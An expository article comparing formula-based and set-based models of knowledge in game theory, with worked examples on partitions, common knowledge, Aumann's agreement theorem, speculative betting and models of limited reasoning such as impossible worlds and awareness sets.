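# Formulas and Sets as Models of Knowledge in Game Theory

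## Two ways to write down what a player knows

Game theory studies decisions in which each person's result also depends on what the others choose. A player acts on what she knows about the facts and about what the other players know, so a theory of games needs a way to write knowledge down. Game theorists and economists mostly use sets. They list the ways the world might be, and treat "it is raining" as the set of those in which it rains. Logicians, philosophers and many computer scientists use formulas, which are strings of symbols standing for sentences such as "player 1 knows that it is raining". Modelling knowledge with sets alone is called the set-theoretic or semantic approach, and modelling it with formulas is called the syntactic approach.

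For most purposes, the choice between formulas and sets is a matter of convenience, but it affects whether a player who knows one of two sentences describing the same event must also know the other. In a model that contains only sets, she must, because both sentences are represented by the same set. A model with formulas keeps the sentences distinct, so the modeller can decide.

The modern use of formulas comes from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) explained "she knows that p" in terms of the possible worlds compatible with her information. From the start, Hintikka warned against inferring "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" merely because q follows from p, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, 2019). Sets entered game theory when the game theorist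 Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) modelled each person's information as a division of the possible states into groups, without formulas.

### The partition model

A model of this kind begins with a state space Ω, the set of all the ways the world might be. Subsets of Ω are events, and an event E occurs at a state ω when ω belongs to E. Each player i has a partition Πᵢ, a division of Ω into cells that do not overlap and together cover the whole space. Write Πᵢ(ω) for the cell that contains ω. If the true state is ω, player i learns that the truth lies somewhere in Πᵢ(ω), and she learns nothing more. She therefore knows an event exactly when every state in her cell belongs to it. The knowledge operator Kᵢ collects the states at which this happens:

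Kᵢ(E) = {ω : Πᵢ(ω) ⊆ E}

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives a version of an old puzzle in which a group of people eat barbecued spareribs and some of them get sauce on their faces. Each can see every face but her own. For a small example with two diners, let p be "diner 2 has sauce on her face" and q be "diner 1 has sauce on her face". Diner 1 learns whether p is true, and diner 2 learns whether q is true. There are four possible states.

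| State | p (diner 2 messy) | q (diner 1 messy) |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true |
| w2 | true | false |
| w3 | false | true |
| w4 | false | false |

Player 1 cannot tell w1 from w2, or w3 from w4, so her cells are {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}. Player 2's cells are {w1, w3} and {w2, w4}. Let P = {w1, w2} be the event that p is true and Q = {w1, w3} the event that q is true. The definition gives K₁(P) = P, because player 1's cell {w1, w2} lies inside P and her other cell does not. Neither of her cells lies inside Q, so K₁(Q) = ∅, which means she does not know at any state that her own face is messy. Similarly, K₂(Q) = Q and K₂(P) = ∅.

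Kᵢ turns events into events, so it can be applied to its own results, which is how the model represents knowledge about knowledge. Player 2 fails to know P at every state, so the event "player 2 does not know P" is the whole of Ω, which player 1 knows at every state. Player 1 therefore always knows that player 2 does not know that p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses a model with the same structure, in which Ann picks a row of a payoff table, Bob picks a column, and each knows only her or his own choice. It points out that Ann's certainty about Bob's ignorance is a substantive assumption, which the modeller made by including only four states. Adding a fifth state removes this assumption. In the diners' case, let w5 be a state in which both faces are messy and diner 2 has seen her reflection in a spoon. Diner 1 cannot tell w5 from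 w1 or w2, while for diner 2 {w5} is a separate cell. At w1, diner 1 can no longer rule out that diner 2 knows p. The states w1 and w5 agree about every face and differ only in what somebody knows, so a state has to specify what the players know as well as the physical facts.

For any partitions, the knowledge operator has several properties that follow directly from the definition. A state always lies in its own cell, so Kᵢ(E) ⊆ E, and nobody knows a falsehood. A cell lies inside both E and F exactly when it lies inside their intersection, so Kᵢ(E) ∩ Kᵢ(F) = Kᵢ(E ∩ F). If E ⊆ F then Kᵢ(E) ⊆ Kᵢ(F), so a player who knows an event knows every event that it implies. Finally, Kᵢ(E) is always a union of player i's own cells, so she knows both what she knows and what she does not know. Hintikka accepted the principle that people know what they know but rejected its counterpart for ignorance. He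 argued that a situation in which a person has learned more is possible relative to her present situation, but her present situation is not possible relative to that one. His possibility relation is therefore not symmetric, so it does not divide the worlds into cells. The partition is an idealisation used by game theorists, and it suits players who reason as fully as logic permits.

### Formulas, interpretations and Kripke structures

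The syntactic approach adds a layer on top of this. *Why Bother With Syntax?* (Halpern, 2018), a short note by a computer scientist who has worked in both traditions, compares the two approaches, and the definitions here follow it.

The basic statements, here p and q, are formulas. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") and Kᵢφ ("player i knows that φ"). Nothing else is a formula. The expression φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") abbreviates ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ). For example, K₁p ∧ ¬K₂K₁p is a formula that reads "player 1 knows that p, and player 2 does not know that player 1 knows that p". So far it is only a string of symbols, neither true nor false, and it is not a set. This literature uses the letter K both for a function that acts on a set, as in K₁(P), and for a symbol in a string, as in K₁p.

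An interpretation π connects the strings with the states. It assigns an event to each basic statement, and three rules then extend it to every formula:

- π(¬φ) is the set of states outside π(φ).
- π(φ ∧ ψ) = π(φ) ∩ π(ψ).
- π(Kᵢφ) = Kᵢ(π(φ)).

A state space, a partition for each player and an interpretation together form a Kripke structure, named after the logician Saul Kripke. Without the interpretation, it is the game theorists' model, which Halpern calls an Aumann structure. For the four states, let π(p) = P and π(q) = Q. We can then find the event for the formula above by starting with its innermost parts and working outward.

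| Formula | Event |
|---|---|
| p | {w1, w2} |
| K₁p | {w1, w2} |
| K₂K₁p | ∅ |
| ¬K₂K₁p | {w1, w2, w3, w4} |
| K₁p ∧ ¬K₂K₁p | {w1, w2} |

At w1 and w2, diner 1 sees the sauce on diner 2's face. Diner 2 cannot see the sauce and so does not know that diner 1 sees it.

The longer formula (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q) means "either both diners are messy, or diner 2 is messy and diner 1 is not". The part p ∧ q corresponds to the event {w1}, and the part p ∧ ¬q corresponds to {w2}. Their union is {w1, w2}, the same event that corresponds to p. For any sets E and F, the part of E inside F and the part of E outside F together make up E, so p and the longer formula are equivalent, meaning that they are true in the same states of every Kripke structure.

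Modeling knowledge as a function on events settles the opening question. P and (P ∩ Q) ∪ (P ∩ not-Q) are the same event, so K₁ returns the same event for both, and a player who knows the short sentence also knows the long one. This argument does not depend on partitions. Several economists in the 1980s replaced partitions with weaker structures in which, for instance, a player can be ignorant of her own ignorance, but Halpern observes that this makes no difference here. The operator still takes events as input, so it must give the same result for any two sentences that describe the same event.

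Writing formulas down does not by itself change the answer, because the rule π(Kᵢφ) = Kᵢ(π(φ)) converts φ into an event before applying the knowledge operator, which removes any difference between equivalent formulas. In a standard Kripke structure, K₁p and K₁((p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q)) are therefore true at the same states. But formulas allow a modeller to choose a different rule. For example, player 1 might know φ when her cell lies inside π(φ) and φ contains no more than three symbols. Under that rule, she knows p at w1 but does not know the longer formula. The rule is crude but definite, and it cannot be stated in terms of sets alone, because the set of states where a formula is true does not determine the formula's length.

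### Three differences that are easy to confuse

Halpern's first argument for formulas is that they "make finer distinctions" than sets do, and he includes two separate cases under it. Later in his note, he discusses a limit in the opposite direction. The three have different causes and require different changes to the model.

A player may fail to see that two formulas are equivalent and so respond to them differently. For example, Diner 1 might immediately accept p but not the equivalent formula (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q). She may lack the time to work it out, or she may never have thought about the state of her own face, in which case she is unaware of q. Either way, her reasoning or attention departs from the standard model, while the formulas keep their usual meanings.

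Two players can interpret the same expression differently. In Halpern's example, what one person calls "red" another may not. Even if both diners reason flawlessly, diner 1 might count a single speck as "sauce on the face" while diner 2 does not. They then attach different events to the same p, so one can sincerely affirm it while the other sincerely denies it, without either missing any information. To model this, the structure has a separate interpretation for each player, π₁ and π₂, instead of a single π. From here on, "ambiguity" means only this difference in interpretation, although decision theorists also use the word for unknown probabilities.

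**Events that no formula can name.** The limit here is in the language. If we keep the four states and both partitions but remove q from the basic statements, every formula contains only p, "not", "and", K₁ and K₂. No formula is then true only at w1, the state where both diners are messy. To see why, we can swap w1 with w2 and w3 with w4, which swaps q with not-q throughout. This doesn't change whether p is true at any state. It maps each of player 1's cells to itself and swaps player 2's two cells, so every cell maps exactly to a cell of the same player.

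It follows that every formula has the same truth value at a state and at its partner. This is true of the basic statement p, and if it is true of φ and ψ, it is also true of ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ. Kᵢφ is true at a state when φ is true throughout player i's cell there. The exchange maps that cell onto her cell at the partner state and preserves the truth value of φ, so Kᵢφ has the same truth value at both states. Since every formula is built from p by finitely many of these steps, no formula is true at w1 and false at w2, so none picks out {w1}.

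A set of four states has sixteen subsets. With p alone, formulas can define only four of them: the empty set, P, the complement of P, and Ω. With q restored, formulas can define all sixteen, because p ∧ q is true only at w1, p ∧ ¬q only at w2, and so on, and joining these formulas with "or" defines the larger sets. Halpern notes that undefinable events can occur even in finite models like this one.

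The example also shows that sets can sometimes express more than formulas. With sets, we can calculate that K₂(Q) = Q, so player 2 knows that diner 1 is messy exactly when diner 1 is messy. We can't write this in the language with only p. In that language, exactly the same formulas are true at corresponding states of the example's model and a two-state model in which p is true in one state and false in the other, and player 1 can tell the states apart but player 2 cannot. Player 2 still sees diner 1's face as clearly as before, but the theorist can't use this language to describe what she sees.

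A theorist may deliberately choose a less expressive language. Simpler languages usually have simpler procedures for deciding which formulas are valid, meaning true at every state of every structure. Halpern adds that elegance has some value, and that a weak language can help a theorist focus on the question being studied. For example, someone who studies only which of two events a player considers more likely doesn't need to express exact probabilities.

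### Common knowledge and common belief

Players' choices in a game often depend on what they know about each other's knowledge, which the four states can illustrate. Suppose the true state is w1, where both faces are messy, and consider the event P ∪ Q, "at least one of us is messy". Each diner knows this event because each can see the other's messy face. Game theorists call an event mutual knowledge when everybody knows it. But diner 1 does not know that diner 2 knows it. Diner 1 cannot see her own face, so she considers it possible that her face is clean and the state is w2. At w2, diner 2 would see a clean face and could not rule out w4, where nobody is messy.

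An event is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Let K(E) be the event that both players know E, that is, K₁(E) ∩ K₂(E). Then

CK(E) = E ∩ K(E) ∩ K(K(E)) ∩ K(K(K(E))) ∩ …

Philosophers and social scientists, including David Lewis in *Convention* (1969), had analysed common knowledge before it entered economics. Aumann found a way to check the endless list of "knows that" statements in one step. A state is reachable from ω if a chain of overlapping cells, alternately player 1's and player 2's, leads from ω to it. Player 1 knows E when E contains her cell at ω. She knows that player 2 knows E when E also contains every cell of player 2's that overlaps hers, and each further "knows that" extends the chain by one cell. So E is common knowledge at ω exactly when it contains every state reachable from ω. These states form one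 cell of the finest partition that is coarser than both players' partitions, so it is enough to check that E contains that cell.

In the four-state model, player 1's cell at w1 also contains w2, player 2's cell at w2 also contains w4, and player 1's cell at w4 also contains w3. Every state is therefore reachable from every other, so Ω is the only event that is ever common knowledge. Then the cook announces that at least one diner has sauce on her face. At w1 both players already knew this, but the announcement removes w4. The three remaining states make up P ∪ Q, so P ∪ Q is now common knowledge.

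This changes what the diners do. The cook rings a bell repeatedly, and at each ring any diner who knows she is messy can wipe her face. If the state were w2, diner 2 would see a clean face opposite, conclude that she was the messy one, and wipe her face at the first ring. At w3 diner 1 would do the same. At w1 neither can tell, so nobody moves. This rules out w2 and w3, and both diners wipe their faces at the second ring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows by induction that in a larger party with k messy diners, all k wipe their faces at the k-th ring. The whole analysis can be done with sets, including the surprising part, where people learn something from hearing what each of them already knew.

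Aumann applied the same framework to probabilities. Suppose two players start with the same probability distribution over the states, called a common prior, and each updates it on her own cell. He proved that if their resulting probabilities for some event A are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the players have different information. To prove this, let M be the set of reachable states. M is a union of player 1's cells, and A has the same conditional probability, q₁, on each of them, since otherwise q₁ would not be common knowledge. Averaging over these cells, A has probability q₁ given M. The same argument with player 2's cells shows that A has probability q₂ given M, so q₁ = q₂.

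Two players can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Player 1's cells are {a, b} and {c, d}, player 2's are {a, b, c} and {d}, and the event A is {a, d}. At state a, player 1 gives A probability 1/2, player 2 gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. They can continue to disagree because player 2 considers c possible, and at c player 1 would not know whether player 2's probability was 1/3 or 1.

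Common knowledge cannot be defined from the symbols Kᵢ alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For any fixed number of repetitions, a formula can express that everybody knows that everybody knows, that many times over. But common knowledge requires all of these statements at once, and a formula has finite length. Logicians therefore add a new symbol to the language, with its own rule based on reachability.

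Common belief has the same layered form as common knowledge, with belief in place of knowledge. In game theory, a player believes an event when she gives it probability 1. If B(E) is the event that every player believes E, then common belief of E is B(E) ∩ B(B(E)) ∩ B(B(B(E))) and so on. The list leaves out E itself because beliefs can be false. For example, if neither of two players can tell states s and t apart, and both give s probability 1, then at t they have a false common belief that the state is s. Neither player knows that the state is s, since the cell {s, t} does not lie inside {s}. Theories of rational play standardly assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge or common belief.

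### What each notation is good for

Besides the finer distinctions, Halpern credits formulas with two practical merits. They let a theorist define a notion such as "player 1 is rational" once, without tying it to the states of a particular model. They also allow proofs by induction on the fixed steps that build each formula from shorter ones. The argument that w1 has no name in the language of p was a proof of this kind, and it would be hard to state without first defining what counts as a formula. Halpern finds that some game theorists also use induction on formulas without saying so. Their papers introduce "epistemic expressions" as functions but then argue by induction on the length of the expressions, which only strings of symbols have.

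Halpern quotes a stronger claim by the economist Yossi Feinberg, who in 2000 called the syntactic formalism "the more fundamental" of the two and accepted talk of events as long as one could put it into words. This condition is flawed as a general test because the result depends on the language. For example, the event {w1} fails the test when the language contains only p and passes when q is added, though nothing about the diners has changed.

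Sets make proofs quicker. We showed above in one clause that a player knows φ ∧ ψ exactly when she knows φ and knows ψ, because a cell lies inside two sets when it lies inside their overlap. Deriving the same principle from axioms line by line is tedious, as Halpern points out using this example. He argued in 1999 that logicians and computer scientists neglect the set-theoretic method, and in the later note he says he believes both that argument and the opposing one.

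He thinks the choice depends on the opening question of whether equivalent descriptions may safely count as one. If they may, he thinks the set-theoretic approach may well be the one to use, and the extra layer is not worth its overhead. If a player may react differently to two descriptions of the same event, he thinks formulas are needed, and that a set model could "arguably" match them only by building the syntax into its states. Each state would then have to record which sentences about the sauce each diner accepts, as well as the sauce on each face.

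## Players who miss logical equivalences, 1975 to 1995

In the standard model, a player cannot miss a logical equivalence because she knows every logical consequence of all the things she knows, taken together. Logicians call this logical omniscience. It follows from defining knowledge as truth at every state the player considers possible, whether or not the sets of states she considers possible form a partition.

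Real people fall well short of logical omniscience. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) point out in *Reasoning About Knowledge* that a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a winning strategy, although the rules settle the question. She may lack the computing power, reason badly, or refuse to accept what follows from her beliefs. For some purposes, assuming omniscience does no harm. When an engineer says that a computer in a network "knows" something, she means that it follows from the data the computer holds, whether or not the computer works it out. But a player in a game has to act on what she can work out, so omniscience is a strong assumption to make about her.

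Omniscience is really a family of properties, and a model can lose some of them while keeping others. Four matter here:

- She knows every valid formula, such as q ∨ ¬q.
- If she knows φ, and φ implies ψ, then she knows ψ (closure under implication).
- If she knows φ, and ψ is equivalent to φ, then she knows ψ (closure under equivalence).
- If she knows φ and she knows ψ, then she knows φ ∧ ψ (closure under conjunction).

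Equivalent formulas imply each other, so closure under implication implies closure under equivalence. The converse is false, so a player can miss many consequences of what she knows without ever missing an equivalence. Between 1975 and 1995, logicians and economists proposed several weaker models of knowledge. We can test each by asking whether diner 1 can know p, "diner 2 has sauce on her face", without knowing the equivalent formula (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q), hereafter "the long formula".

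### Possibility sets that are not partitions

In the 1980s, economists including Michael Bacharach and Dov Samet kept events and the definition of knowledge, but let the sets of states a player considers possible overlap. Geanakoplos worked out how this affects games in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (2021, first circulated in 1989). Let P(ω) be the set of states the player considers possible when the true state is ω. She still knows an event E at ω when P(ω) ⊆ E.

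His simplest case has two states. The ozone layer is disintegrating in state a and not in state b. Disintegration gives off gamma rays, which surprise scientists and lead them to the cause. In state b there are no rays, and nobody notices their absence. So P(a) = {a} and P(b) = {a, b}. A scientist knows the event {a} only at a, so the event that she does not know {a} is {b}. To know that event at b she would need P(b) ⊆ {b}, which fails because P(b) also contains a. So at b she does not know that the layer is disintegrating, and she does not know that she does not know it.

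If the scientist's information formed a partition, she would reason at b that disintegration would have produced gamma rays, and since she has seen none, the state must be b. Geanakoplos also interprets the same two sets in other ways. A mathematician who finds a proof knows that a proposition is true, but if she finds none, she can't conclude that it is false. A racegoer may take in the news that his horse is winning and ignore the news that it is losing. The scientist may never have thought of gamma rays, though a later impossibility theorem limits how far models of this kind can represent unawareness.

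The harm from such errors depends on three conditions. A player is nondeluded if the true state ω always belongs to P(ω). She knows that she knows if, whenever she considers ω′ possible at ω, P(ω′) ⊆ P(ω). Her sets are nested if, whenever two of them overlap, one contains the other. The ozone case meets all three conditions.

Geanakoplos explains nestedness through memory. Suppose a person receives two reports, each good or bad, and remembers only good news. If one report is good and the other bad, in either order, she considers it possible that both were good. Her possibility sets for the two orders are not nested, because they share the state in which both reports were good and neither set contains the other. A person who remembers reports in a fixed order, but gets further down the list on some occasions than on others, has nested sets.

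A bet shows what can go wrong without nestedness. There are three states, and both players accept the probabilities below. Player 2 never learns anything about the state. If both players bet, one gains whatever the other loses.

| State | Probability | States player 1 considers possible | Player 1's payoff if both bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/7 | a, b | −1 |
| b | 3/7 | b | 1 |
| c | 2/7 | b, c | −1 |

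A player who declines to bet receives a very small sum ε, and a player who offers to bet and finds no taker receives nothing. At a, player 1 gives b a probability of 3/7 divided by 5/7, which is 3/5, so she expects to gain 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5. The calculation at c is the same, and at b she is sure to win. She therefore bets in every state. Player 2 wins at a and c and loses at b, so he expects 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7 and bets too. Neither gains by changing course while the other keeps betting, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. (There is another in which nobody bets.)

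Player 1 loses 1/7 on average, even though she always considers fewer states possible than player 2 does. Her mistake is to consider the winning state b possible at both a and c. She would know if the state were b, but she fails to conclude from not knowing it that the state is not b. Because both players bet in every state, it is also common knowledge that they are betting. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in the early 1980s that such betting cannot occur with partitions and a common prior.

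Nestedness alone does not protect a player either. Take three equally likely states and a bet that pays player 1 −2 at a, −2 at b and 3 at c. At a and at c she considers all three states possible, expects to lose 1/3, and declines. At b she considers only b and c possible, expects to gain 1/2, and accepts. She therefore bets only at b, where she loses 2. Player 2, who knows nothing about the state, is willing to keep the offer open. Player 1's sets of possible states are nested, but at b she does not know that she knows the state is b or c, because she considers c possible and at c she would not know it. Unlike in the first example, the bet is not common knowledge, because player 2 must commit before he learns whether player 1 will accept.

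Geanakoplos proved that when every player meets all three conditions, speculation of this kind cannot occur in equilibrium. If one player violates any of them, the result fails for some payoffs and some other players with ordinary partitions. The proof uses the fact that, in a single decision, a player who meets the three conditions and acts on her information does at least as well on average as she would with less information (a coarser partition). He proves this by induction on the number of states, since the conditions allow him to split the states into separate blocks that meet the same conditions. Each player could always ignore her information and refuse to bet, so in equilibrium she must do at least as well on average as by refusing. A bet only moves money from one player to another, so everyone can do that well only if nobody bets.

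The racegoer who shuts out bad news is safe for this reason. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and a bet pays him 1 at a and costs him 1/2 at b. At b he still considers a possible, so he expects to gain 1/4 and would bet in both states. An opponent who knows nothing about the race would then lose 1/4 on average, so the opponent refuses. If the loss at b is 2 instead, the racegoer would bet only at a, where the opponent loses, so the opponent refuses again.

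Geanakoplos showed that, for nondeluded players, weaker conditions are enough to rule out betting and disagreement that are common knowledge. An event is self-evident to a player if she knows it whenever it occurs. Her sets are balanced if, for every self-evident event, the sets can be given weights so that each state inside the event has a total weight of 1 and each state outside it has 0. They are positively balanced if this can be done with nonnegative weights. Positive balance rules out commonly known betting, and balance, the weaker condition, is enough for Aumann's result that players cannot agree to disagree.

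Player 1 in the table falls between the two. Her sets {a, b} and {b, c} must each have weight 1, because no other set of hers contains a or c, and {b} must then have weight −1 to bring the total at b down to 1. So she can knowingly enter a losing bet, but she cannot knowingly disagree with player 2 about the probability of an event. The negative weight explains the difference. If she assigns an event the same probability in every state, each of her sets gives one equation, which still holds when multiplied by −1. Her reason for betting is an inequality, "betting is at least as good as declining", and multiplying by −1 reverses it.

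As Halpern observed, none of this separates p from the long formula, because knowledge is still a function of events. Knowledge is also still closed under implication. The player reasons perfectly from the states she considers possible, but she errs earlier, when she forms the set of those states from what she did or did not observe. Strategic conclusions change because different possibility sets give her different odds, and a bet pays according to the state, however anyone describes it.

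Geanakoplos, working with Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel, also found a way to restore the partition. They included the signal in the description of the state, so that "no gamma rays" is a separate cell. The scientist's mistake is then in her probabilities, because after seeing no rays she gives disintegration a chance of one half when the correct chance is zero. She behaves like an ordinary player with a mistaken prior, and economists already knew that players with different priors may bet against each other.

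### Lists of known events

To break closure under implication, a modeller can drop possibility sets and write down directly which events a player knows. Logicians call the result a neighbourhood model or a Montague–Scott structure, after Richard Montague and Dana Scott. At each state ω, player i has a list Cᵢ(ω) of events, and the rule for knowledge becomes:

Kᵢφ is true at ω exactly when π(φ) is one of the events in Cᵢ(ω).

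Suppose that at w1, where both diners are messy, diner 1's list contains only P = {w1, w2}. She knows p but not p ∨ q, even though p implies it, because the event {w1, w2, w3} is missing from her list. She also does not know the valid formula q ∨ ¬q, because its event, Ω, is missing. If the list contained P and Q but not {w1}, she would know p and know q without knowing p ∧ q. The partition model is the special case in which her list at each state contains every event that includes her cell.

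The long formula, though, picks out the same event as p, namely P, which is on the list. Whatever list we choose, a player knows both formulas or neither. Fagin and colleagues prove that every valid formula in these models follows from propositional logic and a single rule about knowledge, which allows a step from "φ and ψ are equivalent" to "player i knows φ exactly when she knows ψ". A player can know several formulas without knowing ψ as long as ψ is not equivalent to any single one of them. They conclude that no model in which players know events, and in which "and" and "not" keep their usual meanings, can be more general than this one, so any model that lets a diner miss the equivalence must use something other than events.

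In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed a related model for people whose beliefs conflict. Each player has several possibility sets at a state, one for each frame of mind, and knows a formula if it is true at every state in at least one of these sets. For example, a politician may believe in a balanced budget in one frame of mind and in a large increase in spending in another. A player can also know p in one frame and "p implies q" in another without combining them to conclude q. But players reason perfectly within each frame, so anyone who knows p still knows the long formula.

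### Worlds where logic fails

Hintikka argued in 1975 that the remedy for logical omniscience was to admit worlds that are logically impossible but that a person considers possible. Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, credits the model to Veikko Rantala's 1982 work. Economists later applied the idea to the theory of choice.

The model has possible and impossible worlds. At a possible world, the usual rules fix the truth of every formula. At an impossible world, the modeller assigns truth values to whole formulas one at a time, and no rule need hold, so φ and ψ can both be true while φ ∧ ψ is false. A player can consider worlds of both kinds, and she knows a formula when it is true at all the worlds she considers. The theorist uses only the possible worlds to decide whether two formulas are equivalent. A player can therefore know one formula without knowing an equivalent one, so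 she need not be logically omniscient.

In the diners example, we can add one impossible world v to the four states. At v, p is true, but neither q nor ¬q is. Then neither p ∧ q nor p ∧ ¬q is true at v, and we stipulate that the long formula is not true there either. At w1, diner 1 now considers w1, w2 and v possible. She knows p, because it is true at all three, but she does not know the long formula, because it is not true at v. The two formulas are still equivalent, because they agree at every possible world and v can never be the true state. It only represents a step that diner 1 has not taken, from "diner 2 is messy" to "diner 2 is messy, and my own face is either messy or clean".

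With complete freedom over truth values, an impossible world can separate any two formulas. Fagin and colleagues also study a more disciplined version. A world may be incomplete, leaving both a statement and its negation untrue, or incoherent, making both of them true. The rules for "and" and for double negation continue to hold, so p and ¬¬p stand or fall together. In this version it is possible to say exactly what a player is missing:

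- If diner 1 knows q ∨ ¬q, then q or ¬q is true at every world she has in mind, which excludes v. Together with p, this makes one half of the long formula true at each of those worlds, so she knows the long formula. In general, incompleteness is all that keeps a player from knowing a tautology of propositional logic.
- Incoherent worlds block a different inference. "p implies q" abbreviates "not p, or q", and this is true at a world where p and ¬p are both true, even if q is not. A player with such a world in mind can know p and know "p implies q" without knowing q. If she knows that the relevant statements are coherent, she draws the conclusion.

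A theorist could also treat the strange worlds the same as the ordinary ones when judging what follows from what. Then p and the long formula are no longer equivalent, and players are omniscient again, but only about a weaker logic. Fagin and colleagues applied this logic to answering questions from a database. Suppose that the stored facts and the question are each made of clauses joined by "and", where a clause joins basic statements or their negations by "or". In the weaker logic, the facts imply the question exactly when every clause of the question contains all the parts of some stored clause. A computer can check this in time polynomial in the length of the formulas. A "yes" from this method is always correct in ordinary logic, but the method misses some correct answers. For instance, it does not derive p ∨ ¬p from the stored clause q ∨ ¬q. The modeller can therefore state in advance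 why a reasoner that matches clauses overlooks particular consequences.

### Awareness sets and explicit knowledge

Fagin and Halpern pursued the same goal differently in their 1985 report, published in full in 1988. They kept the usual rules of logic at every world and represented the player's limits in a separate part of the model. They started from the idea that a person has to be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. For example, someone who has never heard of a type of computer memory chip neither knows nor doubts that its price is falling.

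An awareness set Aᵢ(ω) contains the formulas that player i is aware of at state ω. The operator Kᵢ keeps its usual definition, and Fagin and Halpern call it implicit knowledge. A new operator Xᵢ stands for explicit knowledge, which requires awareness as well:

Xᵢφ is true at ω exactly when φ belongs to Aᵢ(ω) and Kᵢφ is true at ω.

In the original four-state model, diner 1 implicitly knows both p and the long formula at w1. If her awareness set there contains p but not the long formula, she explicitly knows p but not the long formula. The previous section's rule, that she knows a formula only if it has at most three symbols, amounts to an awareness set of this kind. The set contains p and ¬¬p but not the long formula or ¬¬¬¬p.

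Since the set can contain any formulas, the order of a formula's parts can matter too. A player may be aware of φ ∨ ψ but not of ψ ∨ φ. Fagin and colleagues defend this with a program that works on the left half of an "or" first. It may quickly find that φ is true and stop when given φ ∨ ψ, but run out of time on ψ when given ψ ∨ φ. They suggest that readers test the effect of order on themselves by multiplying the numbers from 1 to 9 in order, and then by 0.

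Most applications restrict the awareness set. The modeller chooses the basic statements that a player has in mind, and the player is aware of exactly the formulas that mention only those statements. Suppose diner 1 has thought about diner 2's face but never about her own. Her vocabulary is then just p. She is aware of p, ¬¬p, p ∧ p and K₂p, but not of q or of the long formula, which mentions q. At w1 she explicitly knows p but does not explicitly know the long formula, so the model passes the test.

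However, when vocabulary fixes awareness, the model still cannot separate p from ¬¬p. A player implicitly knows both of two equivalent formulas or neither, so her explicit knowledge of them can differ only if she is aware of one and not the other. That happens only if one of them mentions a basic statement she lacks. Both p and ¬¬p mention only p, so diner 1 explicitly knows both or neither. Once she starts thinking about her own face, the same is true of p and the long formula, however poor she is at logic.

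The restriction also limits the inferences she can miss. In any awareness model, a player who explicitly knows φ and "φ implies ψ" also explicitly knows ψ, provided she is aware of ψ. If vocabulary fixes her awareness, she cannot be aware of "φ implies ψ" without being aware of ψ, so this condition is always met. Diner 1 can still fail to infer p ∨ q from p, because q is not in her vocabulary, but she never fails to combine two things she explicitly knows. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2024) includes an imaginary conversation between an economist and a computer scientist, in which the economist describes awareness of this kind as "bounded perception" rather than bounded rationality. The description is accurate, since a model built on vocabulary covers a diner who has never considered her own face but not one who has considered it and cannot follow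 the algebra.

### Whether awareness sets explain anything

One objection to unrestricted awareness sets is that they can fit any behaviour, because the modeller can leave out whatever formulas a player fails to accept. With partitions, the player can at least explicitly know only what is true throughout her cell. Without partitions, even this limit can disappear. If a player considers no state possible, every formula is trivially true at all the states she considers possible. She therefore implicitly knows everything, and she explicitly knows whatever the modeller put in the awareness set, including contradictions. Fagin and colleagues concede that the approach may seem to lead back to listing the formulas that a player knows. They also show that awareness sets and impossible worlds are equally expressive in general, since each kind of model can represent any model of the other kind. The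 objection therefore also applies to impossible worlds with arbitrary truth values.

They reply that the model isolates the arbitrary part, so that a modeller can study it and put conditions on it. One such condition is vocabulary. Another is that a player who cannot tell two states apart must be aware of the same formulas in both. With this condition and partitions, a player who explicitly knows φ and is aware of the formula "I explicitly know φ" also explicitly knows that she explicitly knows it. An animal might know something without knowing that it knows, because it is not aware of its own knowledge.

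A third condition, stronger than it looks, requires a player who is aware of a formula to be aware of all its parts. She then never misses the step from φ and "φ implies ψ" to ψ. The condition also excludes a program that recognises φ ∨ ¬φ as true from its shape, without having worked on φ. Fagin and colleagues accept that their framework therefore cannot represent some natural combinations, such as a player who is aware of every part of whatever she is aware of but still fails to infer ψ from φ and "φ implies ψ".

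Limits on computation provide a more informative restriction. A modeller can let "aware of φ" mean "able to work out whether φ is true within a time T". In the algorithmic version that Pucella describes, a player knows φ if her algorithm answers "yes" when the question is φ. Once the modeller has fixed the algorithm and the time limit, she can no longer adjust the set to suit the data. The model predicts which wordings the player will get right, and an experiment could refute that prediction. It also allows the slow diner to accept p and reject an equivalent formula in the same vocabulary. However, somebody has to specify the algorithm, which is mostly guesswork for a person at a dinner table, though an engineer can look it up for a computer program.

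Economists have also worried about implicit knowledge itself. In a conversation imagined by Belardinelli and Schipper, a computer scientist explains implicit knowledge as what a player would know if she were aware of it. An economist replies that nobody can observe this, because an experimenter can only find out whether a player implicitly knows something she has never thought of by mentioning it, and then he is testing her explicit knowledge. Mentioning it may also change her other beliefs. The computer scientist answers that holding implicit knowledge fixed and changing only awareness isolates the effect of awareness, much as economists change one variable at a time. The economist agrees that this is useful, but points out that an awareness model need not contain a second state with the same implicit knowledge and different awareness. The objection is stronger for people than for machines,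 because an engineer knows what data her system holds, while someone studying players usually has to infer their information from what they do.

The table shows which failures each model allows. In the rows on awareness, "know" means explicit knowledge.

| Model | Can she miss a consequence of something she knows? | Can she know p and not the long formula? | Can she know p and not ¬¬p? |
|---|---|---|---|
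| Possibility sets that are not partitions | No | No | No |
| Lists of known events | Yes | No | No |
| Impossible worlds, any truth values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
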